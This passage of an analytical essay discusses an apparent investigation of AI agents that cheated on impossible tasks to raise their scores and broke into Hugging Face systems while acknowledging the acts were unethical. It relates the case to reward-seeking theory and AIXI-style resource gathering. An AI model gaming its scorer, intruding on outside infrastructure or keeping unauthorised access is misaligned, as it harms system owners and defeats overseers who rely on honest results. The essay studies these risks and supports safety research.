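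The agents' written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, since a model's stated reasons don't always match what drives its actions. The investigators also had far too much of it to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR says are often unreliable. The investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model, an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Their investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The agents under investigation may have valued the score itself, or they may have learned a habit of finishing every task by whatever method works, and either would lead them to cheat on an impossible task.

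The incident also complicates one of Thorstad's reasons for optimism. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognised that their actions were unethical and outside their task, but they went ahead, so a model can evidently understand a moral objection without acting on it.

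Defense One (2026) quotes a company statement, apparently from OpenAI, that the tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The company doesn't explain in the statement how it measured this. If the figure is accurate, the behaviour depends strongly on the setting, as Højmark and colleagues argue for reward-seeking in general. AIXI's goal is the same in every setting, although its actions can differ if it expects different results.

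The incident can't show whether the agents would have kept gathering resources without limit, because no one observed what they did once their scores were secure. During the period that METR studied, they never got that far, since they never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. With its score secure, an agent whose only goal was to pass would have no further use for its access to other computers, but one with AIXI's goal and a long horizon might keep that access to protect future rewards.
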